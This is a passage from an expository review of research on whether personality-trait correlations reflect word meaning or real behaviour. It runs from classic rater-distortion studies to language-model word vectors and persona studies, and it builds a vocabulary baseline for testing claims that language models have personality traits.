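Ticking only one category removes the pattern completely, even if the observer makes no mistakes. With *k* categories, every correlation equals −1/(*k* − 1), so a longer list brings them all closer to zero. Observing the same people for longer does not fix this if their behaviour is stable. A consistently dominant man collects many ticks for dominance and few for arrogance, and the counts become more reliable but no more accurate about how the two are related.

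To test whether this could produce the results in the seven studies, Romer and Revelle ran an experiment with eight graduate students. Each student read 32 short descriptions of eight invented men, for instance that Rick was self-confident at the meeting. All four descriptions of each man expressed the same trait from the circle, so each man was perfectly consistent. Four of the students chose the one trait that best fitted each description. The other four rated each description on all eight traits, from 1 to 7. Everyone then rated each man on all eight traits from memory. For each student at each stage, Romer and Revelle computed a separate table of correlations between the traits across the eight men.

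| Average correlation between tables | Choosing one trait | Rating all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate record and similarity of meaning | .40 | .71 |
| Remembered ratings and similarity of meaning | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate record and remembered ratings | .45 | .91 |

The students who chose one trait reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had found. Their remembered ratings followed word meaning more closely than their immediate records did, and the two matched poorly. Among the students who rated all the traits, the immediate records already followed word meaning, slightly more closely than the remembered ratings did, and the two were similar. Unreliable scoring doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because both were consistent across the four descriptions of each man (.85 and .91).

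Romer and Revelle concluded that word meaning affects how an observer describes an act, and that memory only preserves that description. If so, the match between meaning and memory should equal the product of the matches at those two steps, .71 × .91, or .65. The observed figure was .63, so no separate distortion in memory is needed to explain it.

One student's remembered ratings of the men correlated with the immediate ones at only .11, so the student had forgotten almost everything about who was dominant and who was warm. Yet the correlations *among the traits* at the two stages matched at .92. In terms of the two formulas above, a rater can lose the information about people without visibly changing the factors.

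The experiment shows that the scoring scheme alone can create an apparent distortion, but not how real behaviour is organised. The students read adjectives such as *self-confident*, so someone had already put the behaviour into trait language, and the men they read about were more consistent than any real person. A defender of the distortion hypothesis could also say that the influence of meaning has only moved to an earlier stage. Romer and Revelle would agree that it has moved but wouldn't call it a distortion, because on their account behaviour is just physical movement until an observer labels it, and labelling requires meanings.

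They also argue more generally that accurate ratings should follow the relations between word meanings. If some people really are friendlier than others, they will tend to be less hostile, simply because of what the words mean. Ratings by someone who knows only the language should follow the same relations. Because ratings should match word meanings whether raters are accurate or know only the language, Shweder and D'Andrade could not use the match to show that traits are illusory, and nobody can use it to show that a language model has traits.

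The reply is weaker against a later study, in which Shweder and D'Andrade had three observers code a video of four family members and let them assign more than one category to each act. The table of codings still correlated at only .22 with the table of ratings. For example, *advise* and *suggest* were unrelated in the codings but correlated at .51 in the ratings. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers mostly chose one category per act anyway, which is plausible but a guess. The study's greater weakness is that each correlation was calculated across only four people, too few for any single correlation to mean much.

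### Trait adjectives and action verbs

The disputed studies also differed in whether they used only trait adjectives or mixed them with words for concrete acts. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, suspected that this mattered. A verb such as *laugh* or *smoke* refers to something an observer can see, whereas an adjective such as *dishonest* expresses an interpretation of what happened. A man who puts caviar in his bag and walks out of a supermarket seems dishonest until we learn that he owns it, but the description of his movements stays the same.

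Semin and Greenslade tested the idea on 225 students in Mannheim. Each student imagined a typical extravert, a typical introvert or simply "a person" at a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match or a demonstration, or in everyday life. Each of the 15 combinations of person and setting went to 15 students. The students judged how often the person would do ten things, including joking, criticising and smoking, and how well six adjectives applied, including *reserved*, *lively* and *sensitive*. Semin and Greenslade then correlated the ratings of the different words within each group. Thirty other students judged how similar the words were in meaning.

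The correlations matched similarity of meaning at .83 on average for adjectives and .24 for verbs, with no group above .52 for verbs. Judgements on most of the verbs also changed with the setting, while judgements on the adjectives depended mainly on which person the students had in mind.

The result for adjectives is more striking because the rows within a group were students who had all received the same instructions. In the ten groups that imagined an extravert or an introvert, everyone had also read the same description, so the answer sheets differed because of what each student imagined and how each used the scale, not because the people described were different. The correlations among the adjectives still followed meaning, at between .58 and .94. This is about as close as a human study comes to the random directions of meaning in the earlier worked example.

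The contrast with the verbs is less secure. Six adjectives form only 15 pairs, and several of the six, such as *lively*, *talkative* and *reserved*, concern Extraversion, so some pairs were bound to be close in meaning or nearly opposite. The verbs varied more in meaning, and it is hard to say what *smoke* should be similar to. Nobody observed any behaviour, so low correlations with meaning don't establish that the judgements about verbs were accurate. The study still gives reason to expect that word meaning can influence answers more in questionnaires made of trait adjectives than in questionnaires about specific acts.

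Semin and Greenslade also cite a 1981 finding by Gara and Rosenberg that when people judge how similar two trait words are, they draw partly on features the words share and partly on how often they think the traits occur together. A judgement of similarity in meaning may therefore reflect beliefs about which traits go together in people. When trait ratings match such judgements, the beliefs may have shaped the ratings, or years of observing people may have shaped the beliefs.

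### Whether word meaning follows real behaviour

If language reflects some truth about people, word meaning should match the correlations in observed behaviour as well as those in ratings. The average of .26 in the seven studies suggested that the match with behaviour is weak, but a later comparison gave a much higher figure.

Epstein and Teraspulsky had shown in 1986 that students can estimate quite well how strongly two behaviours are related. They took 21 pairs of behaviours for which earlier studies had measured the actual correlation, such as keeping a neat desk and taking thorough notes in class. They concluded that people are decent intuitive statisticians, which is close to the opposite of Shweder's view. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, thought that the students might simply have consulted the meanings of the sentences. They gave the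 same pairs to 60 new students and asked only how similar the two statements were in meaning. The table compares both sets of averaged judgements with the correlations measured in real people:

| Trait | Similarity of meaning and observed behaviour | Estimated relationship and observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .86 | .96 |
| Friendliness | .68 | .82 |
| Extraversion | .61 | .57 |

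Judgements of meaning did nearly as well as estimates of behaviour. In a second study, Semin and Krahé told 60 more students that the statements were based on observing a person for either 5 or 30 days. The students' judgements matched Epstein and Teraspulsky's estimates no better with 30 days, and if anything slightly less well. If the students had been thinking about regularities in behaviour, the longer period should have sharpened their judgements.

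Semin and Krahé present this as evidence that people rely on language when they seem to be reasoning about personality. It can equally support the lexical hypothesis, since word meanings that match real correlations this well must have come from somewhere. The figures are probably too high, though. Each rests on only seven pairs, which Epstein and Teraspulsky had selected to range from unrelated (−.01) to closely related (.73). Such pairs are easier to rank correctly than randomly sampled pairs of behaviours, most of which are weakly related.

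### How much correlation is left after meaning

The best recent estimate comes from *Using multi-rater and test-retest data to detect overlap* (Henry, Wood and colleagues, 2024), which examined 400 pairs of items from two broad personality questionnaires. Between 22 and 24 people rated how similar in meaning the items in each pair were, on a scale later converted to run from 0 (completely different) to 1 (essentially the same). The correlations between answers to the items came from hundreds or thousands of people who had completed the questionnaires, so they reflect how answers varied from person to person.

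Across all 400 pairs, the rank correlation between how strongly two items correlated and how similar they were judged to be was .83. This is a little higher than the .75 in Shweder and D'Andrade's review, and it rests on far better data. The choice of pairs again raised the figure, because Henry and colleagues chose pairs covering the whole range from unrelated to nearly identical. Among the 200 most strongly correlated pairs, agreement fell to .39. Similarity in meaning therefore predicts well whether two items are correlated at all, but only moderately well which of two strongly correlated pairs has the higher correlation.

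The study also used a second source of information. Many of the people had an acquaintance who rated them on the same items, which allows a correction for the habits of individual raters:

adjusted correlation = (self-rating on one item with acquaintance's rating on the other) / (self-rating with acquaintance's rating on the same item)

For *Am able to control my cravings* and *Easily resist temptations*, people's own answers correlate at .56. Self-ratings on one item correlate with acquaintances' ratings on the other at .21, almost as high as the .22 correlation between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of the same item. Each of these last two figures is an average over the two possible pairings. Swapping one item for the other therefore barely reduces the agreement between raters, and the adjusted correlation is .97.

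If word meaning alone explained the correlations, then, as in the two-rater example given earlier, the correlation between one rater's answer on word *j* and the other's on word *k* would be *w* times **u**ⱼ · **u**ₖ. Dividing by *w*, the agreement on a single word, leaves **u**ⱼ · **u**ₖ, the similarity in meaning, so the adjusted correlations should equal the similarities. In the data, the adjusted correlation was higher than the similarity in 377 of the 400 pairs, with an average of .55 against .28.

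That comparison needs some caution because a similarity rating of .5 and a correlation of .5 don't measure the same thing. Henry and colleagues call it an approximation and note that their instructions discouraged raters from choosing the top of the scale. Individual pairs of items are more persuasive. *Am often troubled by feelings of guilt* has adjusted correlations of .72 to .80 with five items, including *Often feel blue* and *Get stressed out easily*, yet the raters judged none of the five more than slightly similar to it in meaning. Feeling guilty and feeling blue are different, but largely the same people report both, and their acquaintances' ratings support this.

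Henry and colleagues take such cases as evidence of real connections between traits, such as a common cause or an influence of one on the other. They also find that individual raters' biases mostly lower correlations, whereas the kind of distortion Shweder and D'Andrade proposed should raise them. This is probably right for biases that differ between raters, which the method corrects for, but the method assumes that two raters' biases are unrelated. If all English speakers believe that gloomy people feel guilty, a man and his friend may both observe his gloom and infer guilt. The adjusted correlation would then be high whether or not he feels guilty, much as Newcomb's raters agreed about bed-making they had not seen. The study therefore shows that similarity of meaning does not fully account for trait correlations, but shared beliefs about which traits go together may account for some of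 the rest.

### Information from outside the ratings

The useful evidence in the dispute over traits was whether a rating of a particular person agreed with information from another source, such as someone else's rating or a record of what that person did. The factor structure did not settle the dispute, because it was the same whether the raters were silent strangers or trainees who had known each other for three months, and a forgetful rater could preserve it almost perfectly. Better factor analyses of the same ratings could not have settled it either.

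By that standard, human trait ratings contain real but limited information. In the two questionnaires that Henry and colleagues studied, the median agreement between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings on a single item was .28 and .36. When people answered the same items again after about two weeks, their agreement with their own earlier answers was much higher, at .65 and .69. Acquaintances therefore fail to confirm a good deal of what people consistently report about themselves, even though those in the larger sample had typically known the person for four years. A language model that answers a questionnaire the same way twice has shown only agreement with itself, which is the easier kind to achieve. Researchers can also hold similarity of meaning constant and see which correlations remain, and some have since applied this method to models.

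The psychologist Jana Uher considers even agreement between raters insufficient evidence about behaviour. In her critique of the lexical approach, she argues that trait words capture how people in a community think and talk about individual differences, a subject worth studying but distinct from how individuals behave. Two raters from the same community share that way of thinking, so they may agree for that reason. She thinks researchers who want to know how behaviour is organised should measure it with methods that do not start from trait words.

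Romer and Revelle's argument also applies to records of behaviour, because every record needs categories and someone has to decide what counts as an instance. But some categories need much less interpretation than others. Two observers with a stopwatch can agree on how many minutes a boy talked at dinner without judging whether he is outgoing. If the boys who talk longest are also the ones their counsellors rate as outgoing, similarity between the words *talkative* and *outgoing* cannot explain why the counsellors gave those boys that rating.

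## Personality structure recovered from text alone

All the raters in those studies, even the ones who judged only words, had spent their lives among people. With language models, researchers can do without raters and questionnaires. A model trained only on text places trait words close together or far apart, and researchers can check whether that arrangement contains the Big Five. This shows how much of the structure a model could pick up before it describes anyone, though it does not isolate dictionary meaning, because the people who wrote the text knew other people.

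### Turning a sentence with blanks into data

Cutler and Condon carried out the founding study in 2022, using the 435 familiar adjectives from Saucier and Goldberg's 1996 paper. They put each adjective into the same sentence, which for "kind" read "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and kind personality". They gave the sentences to DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages to fill in missing words. For each blank, DeBERTa computes a vector of 1,024 numbers summarising which words would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the vectors of the two blanks and skipped the model's usual next step, which turns each vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. They used two blanks because a single one would have favoured short, common words.

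This gave Cutler and Condon a table with 435 columns, one for each adjective, and 1,024 rows, one for each vector dimension. The table contains no differences between people, much as in the six-adjective example with random directions of meaning. The human ratings from 1996 form a table with the same columns and 899 rows, one for each self-rating or peer rating. Cutler and Condon ran the same principal components analysis on both tables.

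The vectors describe the blanks rather than the adjective itself, so they summarise what else a writer might say about someone who is *kind*. Two adjectives get similar vectors if they appear with similar words in descriptions of people, either because they mean nearly the same thing or because writers often attribute both to the same person. The method is therefore closer to Hakel's question, how likely a person with one trait is to have another, than to D'Andrade's question about similarity of meaning.

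### How closely the text matches the ratings

The 435 adjectives form 94,395 pairs. For 75.1 per cent of these pairs, the correlation had the same sign in the text data as in people's ratings, compared with about half expected by chance. In 82 per cent of the mismatched pairs, the correlation in people's ratings was not reliably different from zero.

Cutler and Condon's figures imply that at most 91 per cent of the statistically reliable human correlations had the same direction in the text, although they conclude that about 96 per cent did. Pairs with a reliable human correlation and the opposite sign in the text made up 4.5 per cent of *all* pairs. With 899 ratings, a correlation has to exceed about .086 to be reliable, and the median was .069, so fewer than half of all pairs can have been reliable. More than 9 per cent of the reliable pairs must therefore have had opposite signs, though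 the agreement is still high.

The components agree less well. Before rotation, the three largest components in the text had congruence coefficients of .89, .79 and .79 with those in the ratings. By the convention that Cutler and Condon follow, only the largest reaches fair similarity. After rotation, Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness had counterparts with congruences between .79 and .85. Neuroticism and Intellect did not. These are some of the highest-loading words before rotation:

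| Text component | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amiable .83, sincere .81, intelligent .77 | (none among the top eight) |
| 2 | impetuous .84, excitable .80 | sedate −.80, reserved −.77 |
| 3 | exacting .74, strict .69, decisive .68 | lax −.76, gullible −.69 |
| 4 | introspective .61, philosophical .58, emotional .55 | boastful −.52 |
| 5 | (none among the top seven) | nonchalant −.55, concise −.47 |

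Cutler and Condon call the first three components Affiliation, Dynamism and Order, which are related to Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness but not identical to them. Component 1 includes *intelligent*, which suggests that it partly measures how favourable a word is. Component 3 looks more like firmness than tidiness. Component 4 mixes Neuroticism with Openness, and only seven of the 435 words load mainly on component 5.

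DeBERTa represents individual words for anxiety and intellect sensibly. In the ratings, the nearest neighbours of *fearful* were *cowardly*, *fretful* and *gullible*. In the text, they were *insecure*, *cowardly* and *fretful*. Cutler and Condon also compared each word's correlations with all the other words across the two data sets. For the ten words most typical of each factor, the correlations matched at .82 for Agreeableness, .78 for Extraversion, .75 for Conscientiousness, .69 for Neuroticism and .65 for Intellect. DeBERTa therefore represents Neuroticism and Intellect words only somewhat less accurately than the others, but these words do not form their own components.

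The number of words for each factor may be part of the reason. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, kept the 405 of Goldberg's 1,710 adjectives that earlier human ratings had tied clearly to one factor. Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion each had more than 100 words, but Neuroticism had 59 and Openness only 22. If *k* words correlate with one another at *r* and with nothing else, their component has an eigenvalue of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. If *r* is .2, the 105 words for Agreeableness would produce an eigenvalue of 21.8 and the 22 words for Openness one of 5.2. A component that small can easily disappear if the vectors also differ in other ways, such as how formal or favourable the words are. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same 435 adjectives produced all five factors in people's ratings of themselves and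 their peers.

### Other word lists, sentences and models

Cutler and Condon acknowledge that they tried many models and sentences before choosing the ones they reported, which could have biased the result. They therefore varied the words, the sentence and the model in turn.

The three largest components from the 435 adjectives reappeared in each of three other word lists: 83 personality terms from a dictionary for language learners, Goldberg's 1,710 adjectives, and 17,913 terms from Allport and Odbert's list. The fourth component also reappeared in the two shorter lists, and the fifth matched moderately, but neither reappeared cleanly in the longest. These comparisons are between text analyses, so they show that the text structure is stable but not that it matches people's ratings.

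Cutler and Condon next tried eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch-enemy. Seven of the eight reproduced the three largest components, even one that begins "A woman of contrasts" and asks for qualities opposed to the adjective. That sentence still works because *kind* and *caring* have much the same opposites, so their vectors remain similar. Each sentence was compared with the average of all eight, including itself, which slightly inflates the agreement. The fourth and fifth components were unstable, with an average congruence of .45 between pairs of sentences. Combining all eight sentences improved the match with the human ratings to .93, .83 and .81 for the three largest components.

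The choice of model affected the results most. Cutler and Condon compared 18 models with the rotated Big Five from the human ratings. The large versions of DeBERTa and of RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook, reached congruences of .73 to .79 for Agreeableness and Extraversion and .61 to .68 for Conscientiousness. Small or specialised models did worse. One trained on hospital records barely reproduced the human structure, and one built to detect toxic comments produced a single factor. None of the 18 had a separate component for Neuroticism or Intellect.

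In another test, a multilingual model processed the adjectives in English and Spanish together. The largest component of the word vectors separated the English words from the Spanish ones. A component can reflect any systematic difference between words, so a large one does not necessarily relate to personality.

### Whether the agreement is an artefact

Cutler and Condon expect trait meanings and trait ratings to share one structure, so they regard the match as support for the lexical approach, not as an artefact. They distinguish their claim from that of Shweder and D'Andrade, who thought that raters report what words mean instead of what a person did. Cutler and Condon attribute most of the pattern that raters share to the language, and think the irregularities around it more likely come from real differences between the people rated. If they are right, a text analysis leaves out the part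 of the ratings that concerns particular people, as the circularity argument claims.

Their data allow a rough test of whether the two structures are the same. Averaged over all 435 words, the match between a word's correlations in the text and in the ratings was .70. A correlation based on 899 ratings is typically off by about .03, and the human correlations have a standard deviation of about .11. If text and ratings had the same structure apart from this sampling error, the match would be about .95. Either DeBERTa distorts the vocabulary or the ratings contain regularities that the text lacks, and probably both.

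Cutler and Condon favour the text results where these disagree with the ratings. Correlations in the text were larger, averaging .248 in absolute size against .086 in the ratings, which they interpret as a stronger signal. They conclude that the case for Neuroticism and Openness as basic dimensions now looks weaker, though they do not doubt that both traits exist. But larger correlations are not necessarily more accurate. People make random errors when they rate a word such as *fretful*, and these errors lower every correlation involving that word, while DeBERTa returns the same vector every time. Features unrelated to personality can also make vectors more alike, as happened with the English and Spanish words.

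People's ratings may also contain more Neuroticism than word meaning does. In the study by Henry and colleagues, feeling guilty went together with feeling blue and getting stressed far more closely than the meanings of the sentences would suggest. If the same people tend to suffer several forms of distress, ratings of people will show a Neuroticism factor that similarity between words understates. This fits Cutler and Condon's result, but nobody has shown that it explains the result.

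Neither the text nor the ratings record what anyone did, which also limits what their agreement can show. In *Personality Reported*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shchebetenko distinguishes regularities in a person's conduct from the trait descriptions that people form of it. He argues that relations of meaning and value can make trait scores statistically robust, and even useful for prediction, without showing how the conduct itself is organised. Rating someone as talkative at a party is a judgement in trait language, whereas counting how often they spoke is much less so. On this view, Cutler and Condon have made a real finding about how similarly writers and raters describe people, but not about how those people behave.

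Text can also be analysed as a record of behaviour, which gives different factors. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media*, analysed the Facebook posts of 49,139 people who had also answered a Big Five questionnaire. Their table had a row for each person and a column for each word, and the words could be on any subject. They extracted five factors to allow a comparison with the Big Five, but the two sets did not correspond one to one. People who scored high on one factor swore a lot and tended to be less conscientious. Another factor seemed to capture how teenagers write. Before rotation, several factors featured phrases such as "paste this", presumably from chain messages. Differences in how people write are therefore not organised in the same way as the words they use to describe character.

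### Simple word vectors and preselected markers

Word2vec, a method from 2013, is simpler than DeBERTa. It trains a small network on which words occur near one another and gives each word a single fixed vector. In *Embedded Personalities*, Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025) took 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, computed from a large collection of news text, for 100 trait adjectives. They reduced the vectors to three components and clustered the words. Five clusters fitted best, and they largely matched the Big Five.

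The list of words makes this result hard to interpret. Half of the adjectives came from Tupes and Christal, and the researchers got the other half by asking ChatGPT for adjectives spread evenly over the Big Five traits, so a language model's knowledge of the Big Five had already shaped the data. A significance test showed that the five groups occupied different positions in the reduced space, but clustering is designed to produce such groups, so the test would probably succeed with other words too. Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb concede that adjectives chosen this way would be expected to form these groups, and they leave a comparison with randomly chosen adjectives for later.

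In *Semantic Factor Analysis*, Müller (2026) used 50 marker words, ten for each trait, and measured what share of the words in each cluster belonged to the same trait. With word2vec alone, the average was 52 per cent, and for Agreeableness it was 30 per cent. Random groups of ten would average between 35 and 40 per cent if each were labelled by its most common trait. The vectors therefore contain some of the Big Five structure, but less than "five clusters" suggests, even though the words were chosen to represent the five traits.

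Müller then multiplied each adjective's vector by the average answer 55 people gave to a corresponding questionnaire item, and the share of correctly grouped words rose to 62.5 per cent. He attributes the improvement to the added empirical data. But averaging discards the differences between respondents, so the averages contain no information about which traits go together in people. Multiplying by an average only makes a vector longer or shorter. The improvement may come from how commonly people endorse the items, or from chance. Müller also reports in one place that five clusters fit the weighted vectors best and in another that four do.

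### Unselected adjectives and Reddit

Ayoub Bouguettaya and Elizabeth Stuart avoided preselected markers in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*. They represented each of 2,818 trait adjectives as a vector of 768 numbers and had a program group the words into clusters. Six clusters fitted best, and they did not resemble the Big Five traits. The tightest contained *unlovable*, *unattractive*, *incompetent*, *unintelligent* and *unlikable*. These words are all unflattering, but each also begins with a negative prefix, so the program may have grouped them partly by form.

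They then searched a million Reddit comments, found 1,945 of the adjectives, and clustered those. The main groups were general descriptions, such as *effective* and *patient*, and words for bad moods, such as *upset* and *angry*. The paper gives conflicting figures for how common each group was, so its comparisons between Reddit communities deserve little weight. By contrast, groups built in advance from Big Five markers distinguished the communities in ways that made sense. For example, adjectives related to Conscientiousness were most common in a forum about attention deficit disorder. This makes the Big Five useful for sorting text, but the researchers had supplied the five categories themselves.

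Finally, they divided the 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire into five clusters by their wording alone. Four clusters each matched one of the Big Five traits, including Neuroticism and Openness. None matched Extraversion, although Cutler and Condon recovered it better than most of the other traits. The two studies used different words, vectors and statistics, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. But clustering is a poor way to find dimensions with two opposite ends, because it groups whatever is close together, and in vectors of this kind a statement is often close to its opposite.

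The model that produced the vectors also had extra training on personality material, so the vectors did not come strictly from text alone. Bouguettaya and Stuart suspect that this training could have favoured the Big Five, though they saw little difference when they tried general-purpose models. They also describe a 2025 study by van der Linden and colleagues, including Cutler, in which the largest dimension of trait words in text ran from socially undesirable to desirable. This agrees with the tightest cluster in the Reddit study and with *intelligent* appearing beside *amiable* in Cutler and Condon's table.

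### Predicting correlations from the wording of items

Most personality questionnaires given to language models consist of sentences, so a baseline for them has to work with sentences too. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, Hommel and Arslan tried to use the wording of two items to predict how strongly answers to them correlate across people. Their predictions came from the similarity between the two sentence vectors and did not require anyone to answer the items.

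An ordinary sentence model did this badly, for two reasons that affect any factor analysis of such vectors. Its similarity scores barely reflected whether items point in opposite directions. *I am the life of the party* had a similarity of .32 to *I make friends easily* and .35 to *I keep in the background*. Irrelevant words also affected the scores. *I often feel blue* was about as similar to *I often forget to put things back in their proper place* (.26) as to *I feel that my life lacks direction* (.28), apparently because the first two both contain *often*. Some researchers factor-analyse the similarities among item vectors directly, and with vectors like these they could get a factor for the word *often*.

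Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model further, producing SurveyBot3000. They first used a standard collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs to train it to give contradictory sentences a negative similarity. They then trained it on 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items, together with the correlations between real people's answers. In a pilot test on items the model had not seen, its predictions correlated at .71 with the human correlations. For a stricter test, they registered the model's predictions for new items before collecting people's answers. The figure fell to .59, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in how strongly items correlate. For correlations between whole scales it was .84, presumably because errors on single items partly cancel out.

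SurveyBot3000 learned from people's answers which traits go together, so its results do not show what text alone yields. Hommel and Arslan report that in a 2023 study by Wulff and Mata, similarities from an OpenAI model without such training correlated at only .22 with the human correlations between items. They regard this as a lower bound, because the model had not been adapted to questionnaire items and could not handle negation. But the model's training text probably included some of the published items, which would make the figure too high. The two studies also used different items, so the gap between .22 and SurveyBot3000's .59 does not isolate the effect of the additional training.

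SurveyBot3000 is also a counterexample, because it can reproduce much of the pattern of correlations among personality items without answering any of them. It therefore has no answers that a disposition could explain. A chatbot could have learned the same correlations and use them when it fills in a questionnaire.

### What a vocabulary baseline predicts

A vocabulary baseline is the pattern of correlations expected from a model that knows the trait words but has no dispositions organised like them. For several hundred unselected adjectives, the evidence suggests that this baseline has a large component combining warmth with general favourability, a second for liveliness, and a third for firmness and order. Smaller components should be unstable, with no clear Neuroticism or Openness. Preselected markers or questionnaire items can produce groups resembling four or five of the Big Five traits.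 None of the studies recovered all five traits from unselected words, and the two that found five groups used words chosen to represent those traits.

These predictions hold only if the answer sheets vary roughly evenly over the directions of meaning. A researcher who asks a model to play only cheerful and gloomy characters changes what varies between the sheets, and may get a strong Neuroticism factor from the same vocabulary. The baseline also depends on the word list, so a baseline computed for one list does not apply to another. Karl and Fischer asked 317 students which words they would use for people high or low on each of the five traits. Their list overlapped with the 405 clear markers from Goldberg's adjectives by only 19.75 per cent, and it contained far more words for Openness. The students had to name ten words for every trait, so the extra Openness words do not show that Openness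 has become more important in everyday English.

A better use of the baseline than counting factors is to compute the text similarity of every pair of words and check whether a model's answers to the two words correlate more strongly than that similarity predicts. Suppose a chatbot's answers on the 435 adjectives contained a clear Neuroticism factor. None of the 18 models in Cutler and Condon's study had one in its word vectors, so something beyond vector similarity would have to explain it. This would be better evidence than five factors from a ten-item questionnaire, but it would not show a disposition. Chatbots have also learned facts about people, for instance that guilt-ridden people are often gloomy, which could produce the factor when they describe themselves or anyone else.

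The main weakness of these baselines is that they use language models to measure the vocabulary. If a chatbot's answers match DeBERTa's vectors, the match may come from quirks shared by models trained to predict words, and it would then be weak evidence about English. DeBERTa's training text also included Wikipedia, which has articles on the Big Five, so its vectors may contain some textbook psychology as well as ordinary usage. The vectors also reflect much of what writers know about people, so subtracting DeBERTa's similarities from a chatbot's answers risks removing more than word meaning.

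Plain counts would make a cleaner baseline. A researcher could count how often each of the 435 adjectives occurs near every other word in a large collection of text, after removing pages about psychology, and factor-analyse the table of counts. Each count could be traced to particular sentences. Word2vec vectors are a compromise, since they come from a small network trained only on which words appear close together. Both methods merge the different senses of a word such as *patient*, which is why Cutler and Condon avoided word2vec. Both would probably underestimate what the vocabulary can produce, while DeBERTa may overestimate it, so using the two kinds of baseline together would give a range. None of these studies ran word2vec or plain counts on the 435 adjectives, and the closest they come to a simple baseline is Müller's 52 per cent for 50 marker words.

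## One model describing or playing many people

Word vectors have no respondents, so they can't vary from person to person. Researchers can supply such variation by asking one language model to describe many characters, or to answer a questionnaire as each of them. Each row of the data is then a character or a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described character). The researchers decide how the characters differ, and if they build them from the Big Five, any model that understands the descriptions should produce something like five factors.

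### Characters written from the five traits

Suh and colleagues had a language model read 208 stories and calculated how well each of Goldberg's 100 marker words described the author. The stories came from PersonaLLM, a collection by Hang Jiang and colleagues, who had instructed GPT-4 to play a character with five stated traits, for example extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. Each trait had two settings, and GPT-4 wrote ten stories for each of the 32 combinations. GPT-4 had instructions not to mention the traits, and the researchers removed stories that used trait words anyway.

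Suh and colleagues followed each story with a request for one adjective describing the author's personality. They did not let the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, choose a word. Instead they calculated the logarithm of the probability that it would continue with each of the 100 adjectives. The average was −5.7 for *introverted*, which corresponds to about one chance in 300, and −20 for *unenvious*, or about one in 500 million. To remove such differences in how common the words are, they subtracted each adjective's average across the stories:

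*x*ᵢⱼ = log P(adjective *j* | story *i*) − average of log P(adjective *j*) over all stories

A high value means that the adjective suits this story better than it suits the others. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into three parts, *X* = *U S V*ᵀ. The columns of *V* contain the loadings of the adjectives, the columns of *U* contain the scores of the stories, and *S* contains one number *s* for the size of each component. With centred columns, this is the same as principal components analysis. The first five components accounted for

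(*s*₁² + … + *s*₅²) / (sum of all *s*²) = 74.3 per cent

of the variance, against less than a quarter in people's ratings on the 435 familiar adjectives.

The design explains much of the gap. Before the removals, every setting of one trait appeared equally often with every setting of the others, so the five traits were uncorrelated across the stories. The columns were 20 markers for each trait. If markers of the same trait correlate at *r* in absolute value and markers of different traits at zero, each of the five components has an eigenvalue of 1 + 19*r*, and together they explain .05 + .95*r* of the variance. An *r* of .73 is enough to reach 74.3 per cent. GPT-4 had encoded five trait settings in each story, and Llama recovered much of that information. This design is hard to reconcile with Suh and colleagues' description of their approach as free of predefined taxonomies.

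Even with this help, the components match the five traits unevenly. For each component, Suh and colleagues list the ten adjectives with the highest loadings and the ten with the lowest. Each trait has a fifth of the markers, so four of these 20 words would belong to the right trait by chance.

| Component | Trait that Suh and colleagues assign | Markers of that trait among the 20 words | Stories whose instructed setting the component identifies |
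|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extraversion | 12 | 90% |
| 2 | Openness | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | Agreeableness | 11 | 82% |
| 4 | Neuroticism | 7 | 73% |
| 5 | Conscientiousness | 10 | 80% |

The second component contains no more Openness words than expected by chance, and nine of its 20 words are markers of Extraversion. It ranges from *anxious*, *introverted* and *withdrawn* to *daring*, *energetic* and *creative*. Its name is based mainly on the last column, which measures agreement with what GPT-4 had been told to write.

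A shared prefix may also have affected the fourth component. Eight of the ten words at its lower end begin with *un-*, including *unkind*, *undemanding* and *unsophisticated*, although only 20 of the 100 markers do. Llama computes the probability of a long word piece by piece, so words that begin with the same piece share part of their score. If a story makes *un-* unlikely, the scores of all these words fall, whatever traits they describe.

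The result still shows that Llama has learned a good deal about people. With the obvious trait words gone, it had to infer adjectives for a story's author from the events in the story, which takes more than matching synonyms. A simple regression that Suh and colleagues trained on the 100 log-probabilities identified the instructed settings of new stories with 91 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 70 per cent when GPT-4 was asked directly for Big Five scores. In three of four comparisons, the unsupervised components also did better with a model that had learned only from text than with its post-trained version, which suggests that the knowledge comes from the text and not from training as an assistant. But this knowledge is about people who write stories, and the study did not examine Llama's own conduct.

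A simple control would show how much the instructions contributed. If GPT-4 wrote stories in which only three traits varied, and Llama's answers still contained clear components for the other two, those components could not have come from the story prompts.

*Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, presented at a Japanese conference in March 2025, used one Big Five questionnaire to create characters and another to test them. Zhao, Iwai and colleagues turned each of 120 items from the first questionnaire into a persona prompt. For example, one prompt told the model that it had the personality of *Making friends easily*. For each prompt, Mistral 7B, a small open model, rated the 60 items of the BFI-2, a widely used Big Five questionnaire. The rows of data were 120 one-line characters, 24 for each trait.

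Zhao and colleagues extracted five factors and matched them to the Big Five. Eight of the twelve Conscientiousness items loaded on the first factor, but some items were misplaced. *Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up* loaded on the Agreeableness factor, and *Worries a lot* on the Openness factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model this small relies on keywords instead of whole sentences. They conclude that Mistral has personality knowledge similar to that of humans, which is about as much as the evidence supports. A character defined by making friends easily should rate *Is outgoing, sociable* highly, and a model can infer this by comparing the two sentences.

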